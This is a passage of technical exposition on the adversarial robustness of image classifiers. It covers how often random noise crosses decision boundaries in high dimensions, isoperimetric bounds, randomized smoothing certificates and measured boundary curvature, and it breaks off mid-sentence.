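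The experiments show directly that noise misses most of the images a simple attack can fool. But they can't establish that the crossing probability falls exponentially with dimension, because a modest error in ε changes the predicted probability by many orders of magnitude.

Researchers still use sampled perturbations to assess newer vision models. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compares models such as CLIP and DINO v2, which turn images into general-purpose numerical descriptions. It finds that vision transformers are generally more robust to common changes than older ResNets, and that larger CLIP models are generally less robust than smaller ones. Its robustness scores settle after about 20 randomly chosen settings of a perturbation, or five evenly spaced ones. A small sample can therefore estimate average behaviour well, but the average barely changes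 if the model is wrong on a cap containing one perturbation in 70 million. Ranking models by their robustness to common perturbations may therefore give a different order from ranking them by distance to the decision boundary.

### Training with noise

If random perturbations rarely reach the decision boundary, training on them should do little to move it. Sutton and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 networks for neighbouring classes, adding fresh noise to each image every time it appeared. They drew the noise from balls of radius 3.2, 16 and 32. Noise of similar length drawn from cubes gave similar results. The following figures are averages over the nine tasks for test images and noise from a ball.

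| Radius of training noise | Accuracy | Attack succeeds | Average length of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 3.2 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 |
| 16 | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.87 |
| 32 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 0.99 |

Training with the strongest noise lowered accuracy by nearly nine percentage points and barely changed the attack's success rate. Sutton and colleagues note that attack lengths seem to grow with the strength of the training noise. However, as the noise increased, the average length first fell sharply below its value without noise and ended only slightly above it. Even that small increase may come from a change in which images are included in the average. The attack's figures cover only correctly labelled images, so an image close to the boundary drops out when the network trained with stronger noise mislabels it.

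The cap fraction may explain why training with weak noise does so little. In 3,072 dimensions, noise of radius 3.2 crosses a flat boundary 1% of the time when the boundary is 0.13 away, and almost never when it is 0.3 away, so training has few errors to correct by pushing the boundary farther. To cross a boundary 1.34 away 1% of the time, the noise needs a radius of 32. That is about 0.58 per coordinate on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to obscure much of the picture.

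Sutton and colleagues conclude that removing adversarial examples requires adversarial training, and they extend the warning to other defences that sample noise, including randomized smoothing.

### Whether the gap explains the fragility of networks

Gao, Mudumbai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards unlocking the mystery of adversarial fragility of neural networks*, object that the gap between average and worst-case performance cannot explain why neural networks in particular are so fragile, because almost every classifier has such a gap, even a theoretically optimal one. They instead compare a network's worst-case perturbation with that of the best available classifier.

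Their simplest example has n training points, each in its own class, with n coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution. Two such points are typically √(2n) apart. A rule that picks the nearest training point therefore changes its decision only after a perturbation of about half that distance, which is about 39 when n is 3,072. The alternative is a network with linear units that outputs exactly 1 for the correct class of each training point and 0 for every other class.

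A class's score must be 0 on the other n − 1 points, so it cannot vary along any direction those points span. It can vary in only one remaining direction. The class's own training point has length about √n, or 55, but its component in that direction is typically only about 1, so a perturbation of similar size can reduce the score to 0. Gao and colleagues prove that the perturbation length needed to change the network's decision does not grow with n, so the network can have only about 1/√n of the best possible robustness. They attribute this to feature compression, the network's use of only a small part of the available information to make its decision, and they extend the analysis to nonlinear networks with more layers.

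The nearest-point rule also has flat boundaries, so it withstands random noise much larger than its worst-case perturbation. The two classifiers differ in ε, which is 39 for one and about 1 for the other, and the cap formula takes ε as given. The objection is therefore right that the cap does not explain why networks are fragile. In the two-balls model, a small ε is unavoidable because the classes nearly coincide. Classes of real images need not be so close, and in the toy images of lines the boundary was much nearer than the other class.

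The warning about random testing still holds, because it doesn't depend on why ε is small. A network that ignores most of its input can look as stable under noise as a classifier whose classes really are close together.

### Blind sampling and adaptive search

The exponential number of draws applies to a tester who draws every perturbation at random around the input and doesn't use earlier results to choose later draws. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies an attacker who sees only the classifier's labels but can use earlier answers to choose each query. It examines how many queries this attacker needs to cause at least half the errors that someone with full knowledge of the classifier could cause.

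In one case Głuch and Urbanke study, the data lie on two concentric spheres and the classifier's errors fill a hidden cap covering 1% of one sphere. The attacker queries random points, keeps those the classifier mislabels and averages them. The components perpendicular to the cap's axis largely cancel, while those along the axis add up, so the average points roughly toward the cap. The attacker can then push other inputs in that direction. Głuch and Urbanke prove that a number of queries proportional to n is enough, even if the attacker chooses them all in advance. They also prove that an attacker who wants to do nearly the maximum damage needs at least on the order of n queries.

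The average of k points in the cap has a component of about 2.7/√n along the cap's axis and a component of about 1/√k perpendicular to it. The two are equal when k is about n/7. In 3,072 dimensions, that is about 430 mislabelled points, which take about 43,000 queries on the affected sphere to find.

This method works only if the cap is large enough for random points to hit it. When the cap holds 10⁻²⁹ of the noise ball, an attacker can still find the boundary by starting with an input that already has another label, such as a photograph from a different class, and searching along the line between the two inputs. Repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half where the label changes locates the boundary to within a millionth of the starting distance in 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe this search for a straight boundary in two dimensions, where two points determine the line. Locating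 a plane in 3,072 dimensions takes 3,072 suitably placed points, or about 61,000 queries at 20 per point. With random noise at five times ε, it would take 5 × 10²⁸ samples to produce one expected crossing.

An attacker can need more queries when the decision boundary is more complicated. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on data from two parallel line segments, Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to the number of training points, because each stretch of the boundary depends only on the training points nearby. They conjecture that linear classifiers, by contrast, withstand only attackers who make at most polynomially many queries in n.

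Adaptive search limits what Sutton and colleagues can conclude, because it can find weaknesses in high dimensions without exponential effort. It also makes relying on random testing more dangerous, because an attacker can find weaknesses with much less effort than random testing would take. Testers can run the same searches, but failing to find a nearby error does not prove that none exists.

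## The view that errors under noise show how near the boundary is

A tester who sees no errors under weak noise can strengthen the noise until a few appear, and then use their frequency to estimate how far away the boundary is. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ per coordinate and the boundary is flat, the crossing probability is Φ(−ε/σ). Write μ for the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Solving for the distance gives

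ε = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

Ford and colleagues illustrate this with an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away from the input. In 3,072 dimensions the noise has a typical length of 5.54, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer to the input than the noisy copies are. In three dimensions the noise would have a typical length of 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary.

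An inaccurate error rate hardly affects the estimated distance. A rate of 0.1% instead of 1% would put the boundary at a distance of 0.31, and a rate of one in a million would put it at 0.48. Predicting the error rate from the distance is much less reliable.

Sutton and colleagues tested noise only up to ten times the length of their attack. With a flat boundary, the error rate reaches 1% when the noise has length 24ε for CIFAR-10 or 167ε for ImageNet. At those lengths, a thousand noisy copies are enough to measure the error rate. The copies won't include the worst-case perturbation, but if the boundary is flat as far out as the noise reaches, the error rate can be used to estimate roughly how long that perturbation is.

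### The isoperimetric inequality on the sphere

A theorem from geometry gives a similar result without assuming a flat boundary, but it concerns the distance to an error from a typical point rather than from one chosen input.

The isoperimetric inequality applies to any set of points on the surface of a unit sphere in n dimensions and a cap with the same area. For every distance t, the points within t of the set cover at least as much area as the points within t of the cap. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use the version for sets that cover at least half the sphere and trace it to a 1951 book by Paul Lévy.

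Suppose errors fill a share μ of the sphere. A cap of the same area has an angular radius θ, and the points within an angle t of it form a larger cap of angular radius θ + t. This larger cap reaches the equator when t is 90° − θ, and it then covers half the sphere. So whatever shape the errors have, at least half of all points on the sphere lie within that angle of an error. In radians, the angle is approximately

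Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

With n = 500 and errors on 1% of the sphere, at least half of all points are within 0.10 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.21. If the classifier's errors are scattered instead of gathered in a cap, these distances can only be smaller. For a fixed error rate, the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The distance to the nearest error grows slowly as errors become rarer. In 500 dimensions, the error rate must fall from 1% to about 1.6 in a million for that distance to double from 0.10 to 0.21.

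### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues built an artificial task to which this theorem applies exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere the point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It then classified 10 million new points from each sphere without an error.

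They next searched for errors by moving points along the sphere in small steps that increased the network's loss. Because the points never left their sphere, their correct label never changed. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors with the same search, though this does not prove that none existed.

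The spheres are 0.3 apart, so even the best boundary, a sphere halfway between them, is only 0.15 from each. A perfect classifier would change its answer if a perturbation carried a point that far outward, so the distance of 0.18 is not surprising in itself. The surprising result is that the network mislabelled points on the inner sphere itself, where a perfect classifier makes no errors, and that nearly every other point was close to one of these errors.

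Gilmer and colleagues could read the boundary of a second, simpler network directly. It was an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and the network would classify every point correctly only if each coefficient was between 1/1.3² and 1. After training on a million points, this network also made no errors on 20 million new ones, yet most of its coefficients were outside that range. The deviations cancel for a typical point, but not along a few directions.

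Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to an error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n for any classifier on this task. They compared this limit with 60 networks of three designs, measured at various stages of training, and found all of them close to it. They could include only networks whose error rates were high enough to measure on a million points. The most accurate network appears to fall further short of the limit, with errors closer than its error rate requires. It made no errors on 10 million points from the inner sphere, so its error rate there is probably below 3 in 10 million, and a cap of that size would be about 0.22 away on average. A cap at 0.18, the distance found for this network, would contain about 3 points in 100,000, so the test should have found nearly 300 errors.

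A classifier can be robust on this task just by measuring the length of the input. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a nearly perfect robust classifier by a different method, but also shows how an ordinary rule can fail. A point on the outer sphere is typically about 1.84 from another point on the outer sphere and only 1.64 from a point on the inner one, so copying the label of the nearest training point gives the wrong answer on the outer sphere.

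Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues used MNIST digits to test how much this matters. They defined a hypothetical set of errors beyond a plane perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most. The set contained 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away from the average digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. For MNIST, the error rate alone therefore does not force errors to be as close as they are.

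### When classes share a sphere

Shafahi and colleagues apply the isoperimetric inequality to the classes themselves instead of the errors, so their theorem covers classifiers that make no errors at all. The data lie on a unit sphere. Choose a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half the sphere, and let V be the highest density of that class's data, as a multiple of the uniform density. A random point from the class is then either misclassified or within a distance t of a point with another label, with probability at least

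1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)t²/2)

The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality. The points with other labels cover at least half the sphere, so the points within t of them cover at least as much of the sphere as the points within t of a half-sphere. The remaining points make up at most a share √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)t²/2) of the sphere, and at most V times that share of the class's data can lie there.

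If the class is spread evenly over the sphere and n is 3,072, at least 98.6% of its points are misclassified or within 0.05 of another label. But V can grow exponentially with dimension if the class is more concentrated. If its data are spread evenly over a cap with θ = 60 degrees, V is about 5 × 10¹⁹³, and the theorem gives no guarantee until t exceeds about 0.54. Nearly all of the cap's points are close to its rim, which is 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians, from the equator. A classifier can therefore keep them about 0.52 from every other label by assigning the class the whole half-sphere centered on the cap.

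Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. They conclude that the distribution of the data, more than the dimension, determines how vulnerable classifiers must be. Because nobody knows the density of photographs, the theorem does not show that adversarial examples are inevitable for them.

### Error rates and distances in image networks

The distribution of photographs is unknown, but the distribution of noise around one photograph is known exactly. Ford and colleagues therefore apply an isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise, due to Borell (1975). If a share μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies are within

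σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. This is the same expression as for a flat boundary, and a flat boundary attains it exactly. They tested five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, taking 1,000 noisy copies of each image and searching for the nearest error to each copy. The median distances were close to the theoretical maximum, including those for a network trained on adversarial examples.

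This theorem holds for any classifier, but it does not imply that errors are near the original image. The original is at the centre of the noise, far from nearly all the noisy copies. For example, a classifier could be wrong at exactly those points more than 5.71 from the original. In 3,072 dimensions with σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would be errors, and a typical copy would be 0.16 from an error. The original would be 5.71 from its nearest error, whereas a flat boundary with the same error rate would be 0.23 away.

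Ford and colleagues tested this on real networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were errors, then searched for the error nearest to the original image. In most cases, its distance was close to 2.33σ, as expected for a flat boundary. The network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, with errors farther away than a flat boundary predicts. Training with noise and training on adversarial examples both increased the tolerated noise and the distance on average, but noise training increased the tolerated noise more, and adversarial training increased the distance more.

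The estimate can be imprecise for a single image even when it agrees with results for groups of images. In an ImageNet example with σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda image as a miniature poodle. The flat-boundary estimate of the distance to that label is 0.25, and an attack found an image labelled as a poodle at 0.19. But another attack found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024. If the boundary with that class were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would have been labelled indri.

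An MNIST network trained on adversarial examples was an exception. It became more robust to small perturbations but no more accurate under noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a boundary that is not even approximately flat.

They also used noise to check defences. Several published defences, including JPEG compression and random image resizing, had seemed to work because they hid the gradients that attackers follow. These defences did not improve accuracy under Gaussian noise. An attack may fail because it searches badly, whereas an error rate under noise is easy to measure. The MNIST exception shows that a real improvement could also fail this check, so poor results under noise suggest that a defence does not work but do not prove it.

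### Randomized smoothing

Noise can also provide a guarantee, but for a different classifier. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier by its majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning class has a share p of the votes under Gaussian noise, with p above one half, no perturbation shorter than

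σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. With σ = 0.25 and 99% of the votes, the safe distance, or certified radius, is 0.58.

The proof looks for the classifier that would make the vote as fragile as possible. Suppose an attacker moves the input a distance r. Among all regions that hold a share p of the noise around the old input, which one holds the smallest share around the new input? By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics, it is the region on one side of a plane perpendicular to the movement. That plane is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the old input. Moving the input by r towards it reduces the share to

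Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same vote share loses at most this much, so the result needs no assumption about the network or its boundary.

The certified radius equals the distance that Ford and colleagues infer from an error rate μ, with p = 1 − μ. Their formula estimates the distance to the original classifier's boundary if that boundary is flat, while the formula of Cohen and colleagues guarantees a minimum distance to the vote's boundary, whatever its shape. For a linear classifier with two classes, the vote always agrees with the original and both distances are exact. For a neural network, the vote and the original can differ, because a thin region of errors that an attacker on the original network could reach may not change the vote. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*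 (2025) notes that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. A user therefore has to run the vote on every input to benefit from the certificate.

When several classes receive votes, a more general radius uses the shares of the top two:

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify a positive radius even if the winning class has less than half the votes.

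### Uniform noise and the overlap of two balls

If the votes come from noise spread uniformly through a ball of radius δ, spherical caps give the guarantee directly. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* gives a condition for any noise distribution. Around the original input, a share 1 − p of the noise falls in the losing classes combined. The vote is guaranteed not to change at a new input if no region containing that share of the noise around the original input could contain half or more of the noise around the new one.

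When the input moves a distance r, its noise ball moves with it. The plane halfway between the two centres divides the overlap of the old and new balls into two equal caps. Each cap is cut off at a distance r/2 from the centre of its ball, so cos θ = r/(2δ), and the overlap fills a share 2F(n, θ) of either ball. In the worst case, every point that leaves the ball had the winning label and every point that enters has another. The winner's share then falls from p to p − (1 − 2F(n, θ)), so the vote is safe as long as

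2F(n, θ) > 3/2 − p

The normal approximation to the cap fraction turns this condition into a certified radius of about

(2δ/√n) · Φ⁻¹(¼ + p/2)

If the vote is unanimous, p is 1 and Φ⁻¹(¾) is 0.674, which gives the largest possible radius, about 1.35δ/√n. In 3,072 dimensions this is 0.024δ. At larger distances, more than half of the new ball lies outside the old ball, where the votes give no information about the labels.

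The table compares this radius with that for Gaussian noise of the same typical length, δ = σ√n. Both are multiples of δ/√n.

| Winner's share of votes | Uniform noise in a ball | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 1.32 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 1.35 | 3.09 |
| 100% | 1.35 | no limit |

Gaussian noise can reach every point in space, so the vote can be exactly unanimous only if the classifier gives the same label almost everywhere.

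### How many samples smoothing needs

Sutton and colleagues argue that defences based on random noise need a number of samples that grows exponentially with dimension, because it takes that many to find even one that changes the label. As examples, they cite the method of Cohen and colleagues and an earlier version of Gaussian smoothing by Li, Chen, Wang and Carin, which certifies smaller radii. They also cite UniT, which concerns certified training against changes to text.

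The argument is mistaken for smoothing, which needs a reliable lower limit on p, the winning label's probability under noise. It can get this limit without finding a rare label change, and unanimous votes are the strongest evidence for a high p. If all N samples agree, p is at least 0.001^(1/N) with 99.9% confidence. The next table gives the number of unanimous votes needed to certify a given radius with Gaussian noise.

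| Certified radius | Unanimous votes needed |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 300 |
| 3σ | 5,100 |
| 4σ | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million |

The dimension n does not appear. The same is true for uniform noise, where 1,000 unanimous votes certify about 1.33δ/√n, close to the maximum.

But if the noise is too short, the number of samples needed again grows exponentially. Certifying a radius r requires ruling out a flat boundary at that distance, which takes about seven times as many samples as it takes on average to cross such a boundary once. If the ratio of noise length to r stays fixed, this number grows exponentially with n, as Sutton and colleagues calculate. With Gaussian noise only ten times as long as r, certifying r for an ImageNet image would take about 10³³⁰ samples.

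Smoothing avoids this problem by using much longer noise vectors. At a fixed σ, label changes at a boundary a few σ away do not become rarer as n grows. But the underlying network must then recognize very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on such images. They obtained the following results on ImageNet.

| Certified radius | σ | Typical noise length | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct without an attack |
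|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 97 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 194 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 194 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 388 | 12% | 44% |

In the first row, the noise is 194 times as long as the certified radius. Certifying each image took 100,000 samples and 110 seconds on one graphics card, a large but practical amount of computation. Predicting without a certificate took only 100 samples and 0.15 seconds, but with so few samples the vote was too close on 12% of images, and the procedure declined to answer.

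Sutton and colleagues' warning does hold for the original network, which the smoothing certificate does not cover.

### Limits of smoothing

At a fixed σ, certifying a large radius takes many samples, because each additional σ of radius multiplies the number needed by a growing factor. The alternative is to increase σ, but then the noise hides more of the image. Whether larger images can tolerate a larger σ depends on how their content is spread over the pixels.

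High dimension makes certification much harder when the attacker may change every coordinate by a fixed amount. A change of 8/255 in each coordinate has a Euclidean length of 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image but 12.2 for an ImageNet image. At σ = 1, certifying a radius of 12.2 would take about 10³⁴ unanimous votes. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* proves that, if the certificate uses only the vote shares, no noise distribution can give useful accuracy in high dimension against changes per coordinate larger than order 1/√n.

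Recent work tries to reduce the amount of sampling that certification requires. *RRISE* (2026) still describes certification as too slow for applications that need quick answers, and lists methods that use fewer samples on easy inputs or reuse results from related classifiers. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives approximate formulas for how the certified radius and accuracy fall with fewer samples, and extends them to models that handle images and text. The loss is often small: if the winning class's true share is 95%, 1,000 samples typically certify about nine tenths of the radius that unlimited samples would.

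Discarding some of the votes can make the guarantee false. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, study systems that count only some noisy copies, such as those on which the network is confident. If a system discards nine copies in ten and one class gets 90% of the remaining votes, those votes come from only 9% of all the noisy copies. The proof of the certified radius uses the class's share of all noisy copies, so putting 90% into the formula is an error.

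Their simplest example has one dimension, σ = 1 and an input at −0.1. The system ignores noisy values between −1 and 1, and labels lower values 0 and higher values 1. Label 0 gets 57.6% of the counted votes, which would give a certified radius of 0.19, but the winning label changes at a distance of 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside such radii for a published filter.

The usual formula remains valid if the counted region is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. For any other fixed filter, it is safe to divide each class's votes by the total number of copies, including the discarded ones, and apply the formula to the shares of the top two classes. In the one-dimensional example, these shares are 18.4% and 13.6%, and the formula gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues prove that the shares of the counted votes alone cannot guarantee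 a positive radius that holds for every filter, because a filter can give one class a large majority even when the boundary is arbitrarily close.

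## Whether real decision boundaries are flat enough for the bound

Suppose a classifier gives an input's label only to points within ε of it, so that the region around the input is itself a ball. Noise drawn from a larger ball of radius δ stays inside this region with probability (ε/δ)ⁿ, the ratio of the two volumes. The crossing probability is therefore

1 − (ε/δ)ⁿ

In 3,072 dimensions, with δ only 1% longer than ε, all but about five perturbations in 10¹⁴ change the label. For a plane at the same distance, the crossing probability is below 10⁻²⁶⁰⁰. As n grows, the first probability tends to one and the second to zero. Predicting the effect of noise therefore requires some knowledge of the boundary's shape as well as ε.

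### Boundaries that bend

Now put the input ε inside the surface of a ball-shaped region with a larger radius R, so that the boundary has curvature κ = 1/R and bends around the input. Draw the noise from a sphere of radius δ. Two spheres meet in a flat rim, so the noise that leaves the region again fills a spherical cap. The plane that cuts off this cap lies at a distance from the input of

(2Rε − ε² − δ²) / (2(R − ε)) ≈ ε − κδ²/2

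where the approximation holds if R is much larger than ε. The shift of κδ²/2 is the amount by which the boundary curves away from its tangent plane over a length δ. Once κδ² exceeds about 2ε, more than half of the noise crosses.

At δ = ε√n, where noise starts to cross a plane often, this limit is κ = 2/(nε), which matches the radius of nε/2 found earlier. The limit is higher for shorter noise because the shift grows as the square of δ. At δ = 10ε in 3,072 dimensions, half of the noise crosses if the radius R is about 50ε. If R is 100ε, the fraction that crosses is 0.0028, compared with 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ for a plane.

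Noise is less likely to cross a boundary that curves away from the input, because the boundary is farther away when the noise moves sideways. If the other class fills a ball of radius R whose surface comes within ε of the input, the cap's plane lies at about ε + κδ²/2, where κ = 1/R. With R = 100ε and δ = 10ε, the crossing probability falls to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

A real boundary can bend by different amounts in different directions. At each point, n − 1 principal curvatures describe this bending in perpendicular directions along the surface. A curvature is positive if the boundary bends around the input. Noise spreads over all directions, so the typical shift in the boundary depends on the average curvature. For noise of length ε√n, the boundary is flat enough only if the principal curvatures add up to much less than 2/ε. The 2016 condition of Fawzi and colleagues limits the sharpest bend anywhere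 on the boundary, which is stricter than random noise requires.

Still, a boundary can be flat in nearly every direction and fail this test. At the boundary point nearest the input, a single principal curvature can be as large as 1/ε, so a few directions with that curvature are enough. For example, suppose the region is a ball of radius ε centered on the input in k of the dimensions and is unlimited in the others. With k = 3, noise of length ε√n moves the input out of the region 80% of the time, compared with 16% for a plane at the same distance. In 3,072 dimensions, noise of length 10ε does so with probability 6 × 10⁻⁴ if k is 10 and nearly one half if k is 31, even though the boundary then curves in only 30 of its 3,071 directions.

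### Boundaries with limited slope

Sutton and colleagues extend their theory to boundaries formed by moving each point of a reference plane up or down by a height φ. Between any two points, the height may change by at most L times the horizontal distance (Lipschitz continuity), so L is the steepest slope allowed. The data may have any distribution.

For a class that lies below the boundary, let g be a data point's depth below the reference plane. Their Theorem 14 bounds the share of the class that noise of radius δ causes the classifier to mislabel:

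share mislabelled ≤ P(|φ| ≥ α) + P(g ≤ α + t√(1 + L²)) + ½(1 − (t/δ − L)²)^(n/2)

This version omits a factor on the cap term that can only make the bound smaller. The height φ is measured directly above or below the data point. α can be any value ≥ 0 and, for L up to 1, t can be any value between Lδ and δ.

The two probabilities P cover points that are already mislabelled or within t of the boundary. P(|φ| ≥ α) is the chance that the boundary is at least α from the reference plane, and P(g ≤ α + t√(1 + L²)) is the chance that the point is too near that plane, allowing for the boundary's slope. The cap term covers the remaining points, which have a vertical gap of at least t. Noise can move a point sideways by at most δ, and the boundary can drop by at most Lδ over that distance. To change the decision, the noise must therefore move the point vertically by at least t − Lδ, so it must lie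 in a cap with cos θ = t/δ − L. For a plane, L and φ are zero, and the theorem reduces to the earlier result for flat boundaries.

When the slope L is above 1, the cap term disappears, but t must then equal δ, so the bound counts every point within δ of the boundary as a possible error. If the noise is longer than the typical distance to the boundary, that includes most of the data and the bound is uninformative. The bound already becomes uninformative at much smaller slopes, as soon as Lδ exceeds the typical distance. At δ = 10ε, the slope must stay below 0.1, or about six degrees. A slope of 0.05 already raises the cap term in 3,072 dimensions from 10⁻⁷ for a flat boundary to 1%.

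The worst case is a cone-shaped boundary that comes down on every side, and for that shape typical noise really does cross once Lδ exceeds the vertical gap. A boundary that rises in some places and falls in others can be much safer. The inequality of Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek for functions on the sphere gives a bound for this case. Let M be the median vertical gap between the noisy copies and the boundary. If M is positive and the noise lies on a sphere of radius δ, then

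crossing probability ≤ ½ exp(−nM² / (2δ²(1 + L²)))

For L = 1, M = ε and δ = 10ε in 3,072 dimensions, this is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, while Theorem 14 gives no useful bound. For the crossing probability to fall exponentially with n, the boundary must keep a typical gap M that does not shrink relative to δ, but it need not be flat. M is ε for a plane, about ε − κδ²/2 for the evenly curved boundary, and the initial gap minus about Lδ for the cone.

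If the surface folds back over itself, it has more than one height at some points. Sutton and colleagues suggest using its upper or lower envelope, which loosens the bound.

### Many boundaries at once

A classifier with ten classes has up to nine boundaries around each input. The probability of crossing any of them is at most the sum of their cap fractions, as in Kůrková's sum over the faces of a network's regions. With nine planes at distance ε and δ = 10ε, the sum is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in 3,072 dimensions. Sutton and colleagues extend their results to several classes in this way and note that the exponential factor outweighs the number of classes, provided the number that meet near the input is small compared with n.

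The sum reaches one, and is no longer a useful bound, when the number of planes equals one divided by the cap fraction. In 3,072 dimensions, this takes 73 million planes at δ = 10ε but only eight at δ = 50ε. Near δ = ε√n, seven planes are enough in any high dimension. For an ImageNet classifier with 999 planes perpendicular to each other, all at distance ε, noise of length 121ε crosses any given plane 0.07% of the time and at least one of them half the time.

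The ball-shaped region is the extreme case. In 3,072 dimensions, a region whose flat faces are all at least ε from the input needs more than 10¹⁹³ faces for random noise of length 2ε to move the input outside it half the time. No network has that many units, but a deep network's boundary can have far more flat pieces than the network has units. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) found that some principal curvatures of the boundary grow exponentially with the number of layers. The networks it studied had random weights, so the result shows that such boundaries are possible, not that training produces them.

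### Curvature measured on trained networks

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured decision-boundary curvature for two trained CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and Network in Network. For each of 1,000 images, they used an attack to find the nearest boundary point and computed the principal curvatures there. Most were close to zero, and a few were strongly positive or negative.

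The strongly curved directions were similar for different images. The researchers derived 200 shared directions from 100 training images, and LeNet was much more sensitive to noise within the subspace they span than to noise perpendicular to it. The component of a worst-case perturbation within this subspace was 0.64 times the perturbation's full length for LeNet and 0.60 times for the other network. For random noise the ratio was 0.25, as expected from √(200/3,072), so random noise lies mostly outside the strongly curved directions.

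The curvatures were not balanced between positive and negative, but the paper is inconsistent about which sign predominates. The text gives the average curvature near natural images as negative, while a table reports a positive average for 97% of images with LeNet and 94% with the other network. The definitions and the algorithm subtract the two class scores in opposite orders, which reverses the sign. If the table follows the definitions and the text follows the algorithm, both describe a boundary that bends away from the image.

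Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found the same direction using a new derivation of the curvature formula. They point out that earlier papers used several different formulas without deriving them. They also replaced rectified linear units with a smooth alternative so they could compute the curvature everywhere. They studied a ResNet-50 at boundary points near 50 CIFAR-10 images and ran a more limited check on a larger network.

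Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. After ordinary training, the average curvature near an image tended to be negative, so the boundary bent away from the image. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. Curvature was also much smaller in randomly chosen subspaces than in subspaces selected by an attack, which again supports using the flat-boundary formula for random noise. But neither study compares its average curvature with 2/(nε), the value that matters for noise of length ε√n.

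The distances that Paiton and colleagues measured are harder to reconcile with a plane. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then repeatedly for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. If the boundary were a plane, an exact search would succeed only once, because every direction perpendicular to the shortest path runs parallel to the plane. If it were made of nine planes, one for each other class, the search could succeed at most nine times. The search found boundary points in 50 perpendicular directions for every image. The next table, calculated from their accuracy figures, gives the share of images whose label changed within a given distance.

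| Distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

Random directions between these axes also tended to reach the boundary at similar distances. The measurements covered only boundary points that were valid images, which excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network. Even so, the boundary seems to lie a few times ε from an image in many directions. A boundary would fit both findings if it had many parts that bulge toward the image, each curving away from it at its nearest point.

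If those parts behave like separate planes, 50 of them raise the crossing probability by a factor of at most 50. If they form something close to a 50-dimensional ball, typical noise would leave the ball once the noise's length reached about eight times the ball's radius. The experiments of Ford and colleagues are evidence against a ball of radius close to ε. When 1% of noisy copies were errors, the nearest error was about 2.33σ away, whereas a 50-dimensional ball with that error rate would have a radius of 8.7σ, nearly four times that distance. The two teams tested different networks, so this comparison is rough.

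### The volume of a thin layer around the boundary

In March 2026, a different method avoided computing curvatures. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimated how much of a region lies within a small distance s of the boundary. They interpreted the result with a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. For a smooth surface of area A, and a layer thin enough not to overlap itself, the layer's volume is

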